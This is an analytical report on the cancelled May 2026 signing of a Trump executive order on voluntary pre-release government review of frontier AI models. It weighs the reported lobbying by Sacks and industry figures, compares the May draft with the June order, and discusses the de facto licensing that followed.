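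Musk and Zuckerberg both had reasons to play down their part. The Post described growing hostility to AI among Trump's voters, and neither man's company would have gained much from being known for stopping a safety measure. Trump had also said the decision was his, so claiming credit would have contradicted him. Given these motives, both men would have issued the same denials even if the denials were false.

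But Musk and Meta specifically denied an account of the order of events. A false denial would be risky, because Trump and his aides know roughly when the calls took place and phone records may show it exactly. Staying silent about what was said carried no such risk. It therefore makes sense to believe them about the timing, where the Post's source also supports them, and to draw no conclusion from what they left out. No log of Trump's calls is public. A log could show when the conversations happened and perhaps who placed them, but not what anyone said.

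### Sacks before and after the call

Sacks, whose call is the best supported of the three, neither confirmed nor denied it that week. He did not respond to Cai and colleagues' request for comment on Thursday, and AFP's story included denials from Musk and Meta but not from him.

Sacks's silence is weak evidence that the call took place. A White House official had accused him of going behind his former colleagues' backs, and he could have answered on the podcast he co-hosts. The accusation was more damaging than anything reported about Musk or Zuckerberg. But he may have considered a conversation with the president confidential, and staying quiet also left Trump with the credit for the decision.

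According to AFP, Sacks accepted on the *All-In* podcast earlier in May that concerns about Mythos and similarly powerful models were legitimate and that the country needed defences against them. But he objected to making companies get government approval before a release, which he called "solving a problem that didn't really exist". He argued that Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. He also said that "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to "create a permanent new infrastructure in Washington".

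These remarks closely resemble the arguments that anonymous sources said he made that week. On the podcast he said that companies were already holding dangerous models back, and Politico's sources said he told Trump that companies were already cooperating. His worry about permanent infrastructure is similar to the fear that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory, which Politico's official attributed to him on Wednesday night. The podcast makes the sources' account of his position more credible, but it doesn't confirm what he said on the phone, because anyone who had listened to the episode could have guessed what he would tell Trump.

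The remarks also bear on whether Sacks changed his mind about the order. Officials who briefed him that week thought he could accept it, but he had recently used his own show to mock the thinking behind government review of new models, so they had at least some warning that his support might not last. But he was criticising mandatory approval before release, as in Hassett's comparison with the FDA, and the May draft was voluntary. Sacks could sincerely have opposed mandatory approval and tolerated the draft.

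Sacks does not appear to have discussed the call at length on the show afterwards. The notes for the 29 May episode of All-In (2026), eight days after the cancellation, list segments on Pope Leo's encyclical about AI, Anthropic's beliefs about its models, a possible crackdown on open-source AI and the effect of AI on jobs, but none on the order. He could still have mentioned it in passing, since show notes list only the main topics and several of these were related to the order. He did post publicly about the order on 2 June, the day Trump signed the narrower version.

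## The reported role of economic and vice-presidential staff

Semafor described how industry could stop the order through administration staff, without having to phone Trump. Its sources said the push against the order succeeded because "Musk and others" could appeal to "the accelerationist crowd", including officials at the National Economic Council and staff in Vice President JD Vance's office.

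Semafor named none of these officials and did not say when anyone approached them. "Appeal to" could mean that companies lobbied the aides, or only that the companies' arguments suited people who already thought that way. Semafor also wrote that the industry persuaded "the White House", but the decision to sign was Trump's. Unless he already agreed, somebody still had to convince him, and Semafor did not describe that step.

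The administration certainly had sceptical aides. About two weeks before the planned signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that some officials already feared an overreaction to Mythos and a reversal of Trump's AI policy (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026, *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*). It is much less clear what the sceptical aides did on 20 and 21 May.

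Kahn wrote in Fortune the day after the cancellation that there were "reportedly" efforts to get members of Vance's staff to raise concerns about the order with Trump. He did not say who made these efforts or whether any of the staff agreed. "Reportedly" suggests that he was relying on other coverage, possibly Semafor's, so his sentence shouldn't count as a second source. If he did rely on Semafor, he added the detail about speaking to Trump, which is not in Semafor's story.

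### Baasch and Hassett at the National Economic Council

The reporting on the order names only two NEC officials, who seem to hold opposing views. The director, Kevin Hassett, had compared the planned review to drug approval. His deputy, Ryan Baasch, is a lawyer who came from the Texas Attorney General's office. *Ryan Baasch*, a speaker biography from the Capitol Forum, lists AI regulation among his subjects at the council.

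Baasch fits Semafor's description. In March he told an antitrust conference that enforcers should be wary of intervening in the AI market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). "We're blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs," he said. He had also worked with Sacks to have federal law override state AI laws. By mid-June Axios described him as the person "carrying the torch" inside the White House for Sacks and for Sriram Krishnan, another AI adviser.

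Baasch's documented part in the order is small. Axios's story on the June signing cited one source who said that Baasch and Sacks had pushed for the sentence ruling out mandatory licensing. But the May draft already had that sentence, almost word for word. Either the two men had got it included before 21 May, or they defended it in June against people who wanted to remove it. The second is possible, since Axios also reported that some people wanted to make the review mandatory.

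If Baasch got the licensing sentence into the draft in May, he helped shape the draft, and it gave him what he wanted on licensing, at least on paper. He might still have wanted to stop it, as Sacks did. If he was instead defending the sentence in June, the Axios story doesn't cover his conduct in May. In either case, he shared Sacks's main worry and worked with him on the order. No report describes him talking to Musk, Zuckerberg or Trump about it in the days before the planned signing.

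Semafor's account that the industry found allies at the NEC seems odd, because Hassett, the council's director, had alarmed the industry more than anyone else in the government.

But Hassett had backed away from his original remark well before the planned signing. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), published on 13 May, reports that he told CNBC nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". Wiles and Sacks had both quickly played down the original remark. Hassett may have been clumsily describing a plan other people were drafting, in which case the remark reveals little about his own views and even less about his staff's. Semafor wrote only of "officials" at the council, which could easily mean Baasch and a colleague or two.

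### Vance and his staff

The evidence about the vice president's office is thinner, because no report names any of its aides. Vance himself had sounded like an accelerationist in his Paris speech of February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, according to *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025).

Vance seems to have changed his tone because of Mythos. Startmag's *How and Why the White House Is Divided on AI*, a summary of Politico's reporting, includes him among the officials who received confidential briefings on the model's abilities from late February. In April he held a call with the heads of the biggest AI companies, including Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Ramkumar and colleagues describe him as alarmed that models like Mythos could enable attacks on small-town banks,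 hospitals and water plants that local governments could not defend. "We all need to work together on this," he told the executives. Bessent and Cairncross also joined the call, which the Journal's reporters treat as the start of the administration's response to Mythos.

At his briefing two days before the planned signing, Vance said the administration was "trying to balance that safety against innovation" and was working with the companies, according to Binkley and O'Brien. Either a supporter of the order or someone preparing to block it could have said this.

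Vance's usual role makes it more plausible that companies went to his office. Ramkumar and colleagues describe him as an intermediary between the technology companies and the administration. When Sacks and other advisers were pushing Congress in 2025 to block state AI laws, Vance carried messages between them and the Trump allies who opposed the plan. Musk had also been on a call with Vance about this subject a few weeks earlier. But Vance's office may not have sided with the industry. His alarm in April is a reason to doubt that it did, though his aides may have disagreed with him. Semafor mentioned only "staffers", and nobody has reported that Vance himself opposed the order.

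### Sacks's "own staff"

The senior official who told Cai and colleagues about Sacks's call on Thursday morning said that Sacks made it without telling anybody, "his own staff included". Sacks had left his White House job in March, so the official probably meant aides who had worked with him there and still shared his views. Such aides would probably belong to the accelerationist crowd Semafor described.

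Krishnan is the most likely person on that list. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that tracks corporate influence on government, notes that Sacks recruited him and that he had helped out at Twitter after Musk bought it in 2022. He had also been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm of Marc Andreessen, whom Trump reportedly called on the day of the planned signing. Musk and Andreessen each already knew Krishnan and could have sought his support, but no report says that either did. No report places Krishnan at the NEC or on Vance's staff.

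Krishnan's record also shows how loose the label "accelerationist" is. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he helped broker the May agreements that gave the government early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Constantin says the agreements set a 30-day review window, but she was writing five days after Trump signed an order with the same window, so the figure may come from the order. Either way, Krishnan, one of Sacks's closest colleagues, had been arranging the kind of voluntary testing that the May draft would have extended, so he could have disliked a 90-day window and still wanted an order.

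If the official was right about the secrecy, Sacks and the sympathetic aides were not working together on Thursday morning. This weakens any version of Semafor's story in which staff and callers planned the cancellation together, though companies could still have lobbied the aides separately. The official could also have been wrong, since an aide who knew about the call would have had good reason to keep quiet about it afterwards.

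### Politico's three camps

A week after the cancellation, Politico published its fullest account of the disagreement inside the administration, Nerozzi and Cai's *Internal factions in Trump administration clash over AI policy direction*. The article's main sources were two senior White House officials, who sorted their colleagues into three camps.

| What the camp wanted | Who the officials placed in it |
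|---|---|
| Light regulation, so that US companies could move fast against China | David Sacks |
| A voluntary system that gives the government a first look at new models | Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent |
| Tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, to keep them from China and other adversaries | Pete Hegseth, Emil Michael |

The second official described Cairncross as "caught in the middle", trying to satisfy the industry and protect the government at once. The camps were also not clearly divided. One official told Politico, as quoted by The Daily Beast, that Wiles was "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road" because she worried about attacks on critical infrastructure.

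Sacks is the only named member of the light-regulation camp, and he no longer worked in the White House. The officials put nobody from the NEC or Vance's office in any camp. Semafor may have exaggerated those offices' role, or its unnamed aides may have been the rest of Sacks's camp and Politico's sources may have left them out. The first official spoke of the companies' promises to comply as something "we" had obtained, so he or she was almost certainly on the side that wanted the order. An official who expected to negotiate with Baasch the following week had good reason to blame Sacks and leave colleagues out.

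WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, citing aides at several agencies, describes a simpler dispute, with Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross on one side and Sacks on the other. The aides said the Pentagon had taken a "back-seat role" in drafting the order, and that Michael mostly wanted early access to new models for his own department. Hegseth and Michael may well have held the views that officials described to Politico, but they do not seem to have pushed hard for them in the dispute over the order.

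The order's supporters were also divided. Bessent and Cairncross had quarrelled over jurisdiction during the drafting, and in June Axios reported that the dispute had deepened. Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies in the White House thought Cairncross was not treating the problem as urgent. Because the supporters could not agree on who should run the order, anyone inside the administration who wanted to slow it down had an opportunity to do so.

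WIRED's account doesn't mention anyone from the NEC or Vance's office either. Politico, WIRED and the Washington Post do not name any aide then working in the White House who opposed the order. Semafor's claim about staff therefore relies on its own sources, with some support from other information about Baasch.

### How the staff and the calls could fit together

The timing of events that week allows both Semafor's account and the reports of direct calls to be true. According to Startmag, the White House held two review sessions on Wednesday 20 May in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, where executives could read a paper copy of the order. Everyone there seemed to agree with it. A company that had not voiced its doubts, or had not attended, could still have called an aide it knew that evening. Sacks began raising his concerns the same night. Aides might have passed the industry's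 complaints to him, or to Trump, who would then have been partly persuaded by the time Sacks called the next morning.

The aides could also have mattered later. Semafor wrote that the industry's push had put the plans "on hold", which could refer to the ceremony or to the May draft as a whole. If sympathetic staff told Trump on Thursday afternoon that the text needed more work, they would have reinforced whatever Musk and Zuckerberg said in their calls. In that case, the staff would have helped to shelve the draft but played no part in the postponement.

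One published detail suggests that staff played some role before the postponement. In *Silicon override*, the Post cites a federal official who described late-night arguments on Wednesday, in which somebody was presumably making the industry's case. The official did not say who, and a name would do more to settle whether staff were involved than anything the press has reported. If it was Baasch or one of Vance's aides, Semafor's account would be much better supported.

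The cancellation surprised some of the officials who had worked on the order, so any resistance from NEC officials and Vance's staff was probably quiet or looked like ordinary haggling over wording. If those staff had fought the order openly, Wiles and Cairncross would have known by Wednesday that it was in trouble, and might have delayed the invitations or at least warned the guests.

Messages between company lobbyists and the two offices from 19 to 21 May would show whether the lobbying happened, but not whether it reached Trump. Someone who was with him on Wednesday evening or early on Thursday would be the most useful witness to that. If Trump was already asking whether the order amounted to licensing before Sacks called, someone had probably raised the concern with him, and an aide is as likely as an executive. If he was still planning to sign when Sacks called, the aides had made little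 difference to the ceremony, even if the industry had won many of them over.

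## The arguments against the order, checked against its text

Nobody has published a recording of the calls, but both versions of the order are public, so readers can check the arguments that Sacks and others reportedly made to Trump against their provisions. Cai (2026) published the leaked May draft in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order* the morning after the cancelled signing, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reprints it in full.

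### What the May draft would have set up

Section 2 of the draft dealt with the government's own defences. Among other things, it gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and any companies that wanted to join. The clearinghouse would have coordinated the search for software flaws, verified reported flaws and helped distribute patches, but it would have had no part in reviewing new models.

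Section 3 gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the review, in consultation with several White House officials and the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. They would have started with the classified benchmark and chosen the level at which a model became a covered frontier model. The NSA's director would have decided which models reached that level, after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the head of CISA. Only hacking ability counted, so the review would not have covered a model that was brilliant at chemistry but mediocre at finding software flaws.

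A company that volunteered a covered model would have handed it over under rules to protect the company's secrets. The company and the government would have jointly chosen "trusted partners" to receive the model early and use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

The 90 days in the draft ended when the company planned to release the model to "other trusted partners", not at public release as most press reports said. The draft set no limit on how long those partners could have the model before the public did, so the total wait could have been longer than 90 days. The June order has the same wording. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, points out that this wording could shut out Britain's AI Security Institute and independent testers during the window. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar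 industry worry that a long window might stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety tests.

Companies could have skipped all of this, because the draft contained no penalty for staying out and gave officials no power to refuse a release. Mitchell's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026), published in the Daily Signal the day before the planned signing, reported that the order would put off the question of what to do if a model failed the vetting.

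### The fear that voluntary review would become mandatory

According to Politico, Sacks worried that the reviews might one day become mandatory, which would take a new order or a law. In *Silicon override*'s version of this objection, he and the tech leaders warned Trump that companies might need government approval in practice, even while the system remained formally voluntary.

Clause 3(c) of the draft was clearly written to pre-empt the claim that the order itself created a licence. It ruled out reading the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

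The clause gives companies little protection, though. It limits what agencies can do under section 3 but not what they can do under other laws, and a later order could delete it. Section 5 also includes the standard provision that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company that felt coerced could not have sued under the clause.

The clause also does nothing about informal pressure. A company that sells to federal agencies has good reason to submit its models even if no official requires it to. When the administration finished the review framework in August, a source familiar with the discussions said it relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

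Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, found two gaps that would add to this pressure. The June order, which he was writing about, sets no deadline for officials to decide whether a model is covered or to give their views on trusted partners, and neither does the May draft. A company that enters the process voluntarily could get stuck at either point. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the order was a step in the right direction. But he told The Register, in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, that so much discretion could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

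Sacks's objection is therefore poor as a description of the text. It is much better as a prediction of how officials might use it.

### Minor updates

Sacks also argued that the order could slow the smaller updates that companies release between major models. Officials involved in drafting the order told the Post that 90 days was a maximum and that it would not delay minor updates.

The officials were right that 90 days was a maximum, but the draft doesn't support the rest of their answer. It never mentions updates or versions. A model is covered if it reaches a certain level of hacking ability, so a slightly better version of a covered model would normally be covered too. The agencies could have exempted minor updates when they designed the framework, but on 21 May companies had only the officials' assurance that this would happen.

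The order Trump signed in June has the same gap, and by then Sacks had accepted the assurance. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong essay, he wrote that people in the discussions had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos. He gave Anthropic's move from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 as an example of what it would not cover. The order's text contains neither the limit nor the example. The essay also disputes his example, on the grounds that Opus 4.8 is substantially better at hacking than Opus 4.7.

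### A future president

Sacks warned Trump that a later administration could abuse the review system, and pointed to Joe Biden's AI rules. Officials replied that the order would not bind a later administration.

They were legally correct. The next president could order stricter reviews, within the limits of the law, whether or not Trump had signed this order. But their reply also undermines the disclaimer, which would not bind a later administration either.

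A future administration would inherit a working system for assessing AI models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order disclaims licensing but builds "the scaffolding" for it through a government benchmark that can measure when a model becomes dangerous. The essay presents this as a strength. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, a scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favours light regulation, approves of much of the order but warns that this feature could give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

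It is hard to say how much this machinery would matter, because CAISI was already testing models and a successor would inherit that too. Sacks's own example, Biden's order, is not very alarming, because Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) recounts that the order required frontier labs to share safety test results with the government.

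### China

Supporters and opponents of the order both cited China. Sacks told Trump that reviews could slow innovation and cause the United States to lose its lead. Some officials argued that without reviews, China could use new American models to attack the United States.

The draft would have delayed releases, but a company could have kept training its next model while the government examined the current one. It would still have lost up to three months of sales and of learning from its users. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accepted that participating labs would ship later than others, and Chinese labs would not have participated.

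The officials' argument depends on defenders getting a useful head start. Ferren's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the June order as an attempt to provide one by giving defenders early access to the models. But the head start ends when any comparable model becomes available. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly matched Mythos about a month after Anthropic announced it, so holding back a single model for 90 days might have given defenders a head start of much less than 90 days. The order would have worked best if every leading American company joined and Chinese companies stayed well behind.

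In August the administration exempted open models, which anyone can download and run, from its framework. Many of the best open models are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". His agreement that the system could favour Chinese companies is some evidence for Sacks's argument, since he was hardly an ally of Sacks. But he was criticising an exemption that the May draft did not contain, and neither man estimated the effect.

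Sacks's argument about China is reasonable if companies have to wait the full 90 days for each model, but much weaker if the wait is shorter.

### Companies that already cooperate

Sacks was right when he told Trump that companies were already cooperating. Three had just signed the testing agreements with CAISI, and Anthropic had held Mythos back without being ordered to.

But this argument fits badly with his warning about China. If companies could hand over models for testing and still stay ahead of China, a voluntary order extending the practice would do little harm, unless the testing took much longer.

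Companies had been dealing with CAISI, a civilian body that sets standards, but the May draft would also have put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models were covered. The draft doesn't mention CAISI, and according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), the signed order gives it no role either. A source told Axios that CAISI had to take down an announcement of its new testing agreements while the White House worked on the order.

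Frazier and Rozenshtein thought informal cooperation was a reason to have an order. Without one, they argued, the government would still get access to new models, but through back channels and on terms it set case by case. They quoted Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who had called this arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". Ball still opposed the order. He could not see what intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer, and he objected to classified rules that most AI researchers would not be cleared to read.

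### Ninety, thirty or fourteen days

The industry's most specific request was to cut the order's main number, the 90-day pre-release window, to 14 days. A summary of Axios's reporting, *Trump's AI Executive Order Lands Thursday With a 90-Day Pre-Release Window*, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that wanted this. If that is right, two companies that supported the order also wanted the shorter window.

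Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Chilson pointed to a recent period in which companies released six models in three months, or about one every 15 days. At that rate, the average number of models under review at any moment is the length of the window in days divided by 15. The last column below assumes the government covers only two of the six models, or one every 45 days, and so divides by 45.

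| Review window | Under review on average, all six covered | Under review on average, two of six covered |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (May draft) | 6 | 2 |
| 30 days (June order) | 2 | 0.7 |
| 14 days (industry request) | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The middle column assumes that companies release models at even intervals and volunteer every one, and that the government covers each model and uses its full review window. In practice, many models would fall below the threshold and officials could finish early, so the average number under review would probably be lower at the same release rate. But companies often release models close together to compete with each other, and the number under review could then rise well above the average for a few weeks.

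A 90-day window would delay each model by 90 days, but after the first three months, models would still come out every 15 days. To keep that pace, reviewers would have to handle about six models at a time, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources. If the reviewers fell behind, the delay would grow, or they would have to let some models through without a full review.

A 90-day lag is long for a single company. A company that finished a new model every 45 days would always have two better models waiting while it sold an older one. The LessWrong essay, which on balance welcomes the June order, also calls 90 days too long because it exceeds an entire product cycle.

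A short window has a drawback too, because the government would have little time to get flaws fixed before the next group of users received the model. In 14 days it might find many of the flaws that a model like Mythos could exploit, since Anthropic had spent a few weeks using Mythos to find the flaws it announced in April. The trusted partners' early access would have to provide most of the time for fixes.

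### What changed in June

The leaked draft differs in very few places from the official text of the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

| Part of the order | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1, purpose | Keep the US lead in AI, avoid burdensome regulation, strengthen security | Same, with small edits to the wording |
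| Section 2, government defences and Treasury clearinghouse | Deadlines of 30 or 60 days | Same tasks and deadlines |
| Section 3, officials to consult | Includes the director of NIST | Includes the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
| 3(a), classified benchmark | NSA director decides which models are covered | Same |
| 3(b)(i), asking whether a model is covered | Voluntary | Same |
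| 3(b)(ii), government access | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| 3(b)(iii), trusted partners | Company and government choose them together | Same |
| 3(c), licensing disclaimer | Rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing | Same, word for word |
| Section 4, criminal hackers | Attorney general prioritises prosecutions | Same |
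| Section 5, general provisions | No rights enforceable in court | Same, with small edits to the wording |

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable changes: the shorter window and the addition of the commerce secretary. The second looks minor, since NIST is part of the Commerce Department and its director already answers to the secretary.

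The licensing disclaimer predates the June version of the order. It is in the leaked text, and *Silicon override* and Frazier and Rozenshtein both quoted it from a draft in May. But The New York Times said that the June version had added it, and TechTarget wrote that the final version "clarified" the point. The mistake matters because it makes the concession look bigger than it was, as if Trump had turned down an order that allowed licensing and later signed one that ruled it out.

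Most of the reported objections apply equally to the order Trump signed. It still has no exemption for minor updates, and a later president could still build on it. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and Vance's former counsel, wrote that the fear of a voluntary system becoming mandatory remained. He thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Ball called the shorter window a very small concession compared with what he had expected from Trump's remarks.

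Sacks disagreed, calling the change from 90 to 30 days "a game changer" that would let companies take part without delaying new models. He had an interest in describing the outcome as a success, but his claim has some support, since the shorter window cuts the number of models under review by two thirds. If he meant what he said, the length of the window mattered more to his opposition than the warnings about licensing suggest. Trump cannot have considered licensing an absolute objection, because he signed a text that dealt with it in the same words as the one he had rejected.

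### Whether licensing came anyway

When Trump signed the June order, Ball said it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". By the end of the month, the government had restricted the newest models of two leading companies.

The first was Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at that scale, so it had to shut the models down for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an essay by Rozenshtein. The models came back on 1 July, according to Conner's Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

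On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. It said it did so at the government's request and had told officials about the partners' participation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Post's sources had used almost the same words in May to describe what companies might end up needing.

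The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which quotes these statements, argues that a series of steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The centre is a liberal think tank and a critic of Trump, but a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done* (2026), came to the same conclusion. It treated the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases as proof that the June order had really established "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

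The two cases do show that companies could not count on releasing a model when they wanted to, but they are much weaker evidence that the order was the cause. Commerce acted against Anthropic under export control law, which the order neither created nor changed, so the department could have tried the same thing if Trump had never signed an AI order. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export control law was itself a doubtful basis for the action, partly because Trump's own Commerce Department had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have put model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the control list.

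The timing also suggests that the order was not the cause. The agencies had until about 1 August to design the benchmark and the framework, so Anthropic probably had no finished process to follow or ignore on 12 June. Commerce stepped in after the release, whereas the order provides for a review beforehand. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system".

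The GPT-5.6 case is harder to classify. Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the order's voluntary system to shape the release of both models. That is hard to reconcile with the export directive in Anthropic's case, but OpenAI's release does look like an early version of section 3. The company showed officials the models in advance, gave selected partners early access and delayed the wider release. The release may have been modeled on the order even though the framework was unfinished.

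But OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to agree. The government had just taken a competitor's best models offline. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note, and it almost certainly did, although the company has not said so. Officials had also been influencing who could use new models before there was an order. According to the LessWrong essay, the government had vetoed some plans to give more organisations access to Mythos. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the wider pattern of interventions in individual companies without clear rules as a "shadow AI policy".

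The people who warned Trump about de facto licensing were therefore right that companies might soon need the government's approval in practice, but they were probably wrong that the order would cause this. Stopping the order would not have removed the powers that officials used in June. Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted in May that without settled rules the government would act case by case, which describes the June events better.

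The two channels became harder to separate in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 4 August the White House went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, who agreed to it. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but Axios found that it doesn't clearly define either term. It also limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, and Nolan takes these employees to be the company's own staff. If so, the review could slow down research as well as sales, because companies use their unreleased models in their own work.

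The White House decided not to publish the framework, and nothing in the order requires it to, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Thierer shared Sacks' fear, but he was describing the system that Trump's order had produced.

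Conner's October Lawfare analysis has the phrase "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in its title. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments. His open questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. As long as the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company that delays a release is following the framework or avoiding a repeat of what happened to Anthropic. A company that declined the review and released a covered model anyway would be a much better test.

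## Other reasons for the cancellation, and the callers' interests

Sources also gave reporters explanations other than the phone calls. Some said too few chief executives could come to the ceremony, and one said Trump had never wanted to regulate AI. Others had been describing a fight between agencies over who would run the review. The calls matter less if any of these would have stopped the signing anyway.

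### Absent chief executives

The alternative explanation with the most sources is that some chief executives could not come at such short notice. Four people familiar with the planning told Cai and colleagues that this was part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were expected to send more junior executives, so at least three of the five company heads on the White House's list would have been missing.

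Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also relies on four people, possibly the same four. Some of them mentioned absent chief executives, though Nextgov called the reason for the postponement "not entirely clear". A government official offered Axios a similar explanation that day, but only as a guess: "It could be CEOs, or egos in general."

Axios described the event as a planned photo opportunity with technology executives around the president. Having their deputies there instead would have made the industry's support look weak. Trump could have signed the order without an audience, but this concern could have been enough to postpone the ceremony. That explanation fits the White House's e-mail to guests, which promised a later date.

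The timing fits this explanation less well. Some of the chief executives had probably declined by Wednesday night, but the White House waited until about three hours before the ceremony to call it off, when other guests were already travelling. No source describes Trump himself as bothered by the guest list, either.

Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the draft, and the version he signed in June had a review window a third as long. Absent guests also can't explain why he shelved the draft, because he could have signed the same text a week later with the guests present.

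The guest list and the call from Sacks could easily have both contributed to the cancellation. If Trump already expected a disappointing ceremony, he would have had little to lose by cancelling it. Officials also had a reason to mention the absences, since a scheduling problem is less embarrassing than being overruled at the request of a former colleague. But Politico's four sources said only that the absences were part of the reason.

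Zuckerberg's expected absence is weak evidence of his view of the order, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were not coming either and both companies supported it. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reports that several chief executives who couldn't attend still signalled support.

### Trump's dislike of regulation

A single Axios source, who was pleased about the cancellation, said the main reason for it was that Trump "just hates regulation." Trump's record supports the description. In December 2025 he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered onerous, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story.

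Trump's dislike of regulation can't explain why the plan changed overnight, because he disliked it just as much on Wednesday, when his staff sent out the invitations. Either he learned something new about the order, or somebody persuaded him to see it differently.

Trump may not have looked at the text carefully until Thursday. Presidents rely on their staff to describe what they are about to sign, and his staff could honestly have described this order as a voluntary cybersecurity programme that the big companies had helped to write. Trump might then not have thought of it as regulation until somebody called it that. Sacks is the most likely person to have done so, because he reportedly warned that the voluntary review would become a licensing system.

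Trump's dislike of regulation explains the shelving better than the guest list does, since someone who objects to an order's contents will want them changed. But it did not stop him from signing a nearly identical order 12 days later. It is most useful for explaining why a short conversation could have had such a large effect. The Axios source did not treat Trump's dislike of regulation as a complete alternative to Sacks's influence, and also mentioned that Sacks hated the order too.

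### The dispute over agency roles

The agencies' dispute had delayed the order well before the calls to Trump. On 13 May, Axios reported that disagreements among officials and preparations for Trump's trip to China were holding up the federal response to Mythos. One industry source described a tug-of-war over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should test advanced models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes a person who called the dispute a "knife fight".

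Commerce had tried to secure its position that month. On 5 May its standards agency, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI would be the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems. But CAISI soon had to take the page down, and before the invitations went out, the May draft had already given the main roles to the NSA and Treasury instead of Commerce.

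Companies also had complaints about the agencies' roles. One of Politico's sources said industry officials wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews, and the draft largely put those agencies in charge. A technology industry source told Axios it was unclear why Treasury should have a leading role in finding and fixing software flaws, or what its "substantive expertise" was. CISA and NIST normally find and fix such flaws.

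The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* presents the cancellation as part of a three-way fight between Commerce, the intelligence agencies and pro-industry aides that had paralysed federal AI policy. This describes early May well but explains the cancellation on 21 May less well, because by then the White House had a text it was ready to publish. No source says that Commerce, Treasury or the intelligence agencies asked Trump to stop the signing, or that Sacks raised their roles with Trump.

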